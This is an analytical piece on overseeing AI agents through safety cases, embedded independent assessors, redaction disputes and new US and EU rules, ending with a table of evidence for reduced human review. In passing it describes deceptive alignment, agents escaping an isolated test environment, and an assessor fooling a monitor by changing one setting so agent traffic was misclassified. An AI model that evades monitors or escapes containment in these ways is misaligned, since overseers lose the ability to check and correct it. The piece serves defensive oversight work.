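In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment. OpenAI thinks developers should be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier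 AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

A company could use the same method to justify reading less. It might claim, for example, that people need to read very few sessions in which an agent can edit only a closed-off copy of a project. That claim depends on at least three others:

- The agent can't reach anything outside the copy.
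- Someone or something reliable checks the code before it joins the shared codebase.
- The logs would show an attempt to get out.

The company would then give evidence for each, such as the results of tests in which staff tried to break out.

Writing the argument down lets an outsider challenge a particular step. An assessor could point out that OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and ask what has changed since. A general assurance that the company reviews its agents carefully would give the assessor much less to test.

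A safety case can still persuade people of something false. The company writes it and chooses the evidence, and a neat argument may distract readers from a weak premise. One of the two hazards in the *Clear, Compelling Arguments* case study is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it benefits from appearing safe. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against this hazard, since a deceptive model would behave well too. Evidence that the model could not do the damage even if it tried is much more useful.

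### What outside assessors can find, and what they can publish

An outsider who sees only a company's documents has to trust that they describe the systems correctly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving assessors access like an employee's. In a March 2026 pilot, one person from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its internal monitoring. METR found that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the automated reviewer was much less likely to read it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

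Such access has since expanded. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

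In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had exercised its right to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that evidence had been redacted. But readers can't check whether the redacted evidence supports those conclusions, and METR itself found that much of it was open to several interpretations.

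The arrangement did let METR disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that could veto reports might well have blocked that finding.

OpenAI began its own programme in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on scope, disputes, publication and conflicts of interest, with waiting periods meant to limit those conflicts. The assessors examine model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

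Assessors' independence is still a problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also receives model access and computing credits from the companies it assesses. It can't do the work without their cooperation, whereas an FDA inspector doesn't depend on a sponsor's goodwill in this way.

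The assessors can't make up for the shortage of readers, either. At ADAMON's 2.6 hours per case, six people working on this full-time could examine about 92 sessions a week in depth. Assessors are more useful when they test the company's process, for instance by planting cases that its readers don't know about or by tracing a past incident from the first flag to the final repair.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and to government if that fails. The company would publish its response to the findings. The paper also mentions contracts that let a developer withdraw before publication. Such contracts would defeat much of the purpose, because the public might then see mostly the assessments that went well.

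Under the clinical trial guideline E6(R3), regulators should not routinely ask for the reports of a sponsor's own auditors, since auditors may write less frankly if they expect regulators to read their reports. AI companies have a similar worry about lawsuits, and an American court has forced a bank, Capital One, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company could reasonably keep some internal audits private, but only if outsiders have another way to examine the same systems.

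### What the law requires

Some laws now cover parts of this, but they mostly concern assessments and audits rather than how much people read. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, California's SB 53 requires frontier model developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They go to the state, so the law doesn't give the public GovAI's figures.

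Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, is closer to a trial audit. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and each year they must hire a third party to audit whether they comply with the law. Such an audit can show that a company keeps its commitments, but it may reveal little about whether those commitments are strict enough, because the developer writes the framework.

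The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with the Californian and EU rules in mind, covers some internal use where a model might get around oversight. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, but only of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A developer's own coding agents would not normally count as high-risk.

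None of these provisions on assessment and audit sets a minimum share of agent sessions for people to read or requires a company to publish what its review misses. The companies' other commitments are voluntary. For example, Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### What a company would have to show

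Together, the trial rules and GovAI's recommendations give a short list of evidence that an outsider could reasonably demand before agreeing to let people read only a small selection of sessions.

| What the company shows | How an outsider could test it |
|---|---|
| The failures and actions that matter most, named before it cuts any reading | Compare the list with past incidents and with what agents have permission to do |
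| A complete list of sessions, with the share the automated reviewer reads in each class | Compare the list with the computers' own records |
| The number of planted cases, and how many a person received and recognised | Plant new cases without telling the readers |
| Results of random examinations in every class, including the "safe" ones | Draw a fresh random sample and examine it separately |
| Acceptable ranges, with a response fixed in advance for each | Find a past breach and check what the company did |
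| The time from an action to its detection, and from detection to repair | Trace several real incidents through the logs |
| A senior person who answers for the result, and a list of unresolved findings | Question that person and follow up old findings |

Companies need to set the acceptable ranges carefully, because people will soon stop taking a limit seriously if chance alone often breaches it. Suppose a company plants 50 cases every quarter and promises to act if readers receive and recognise fewer than 40. If the true success rate is 90%, the company will have to act because of chance in only about 1% of quarters, but if the rate has fallen to 70%, it will have to act in 92% of them. It might then restore human approval for certain actions until it understands what went wrong.

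This evidence can justify lighter human review where failures are common enough to measure or do limited harm. The worst failures are too rare for it to measure, so it can't justify letting agents make irreversible changes without approval. For those changes, the company would have to show that it blocks agents from acting without permission. An assessor can test the block directly by trying to get an agent past it, much as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring.
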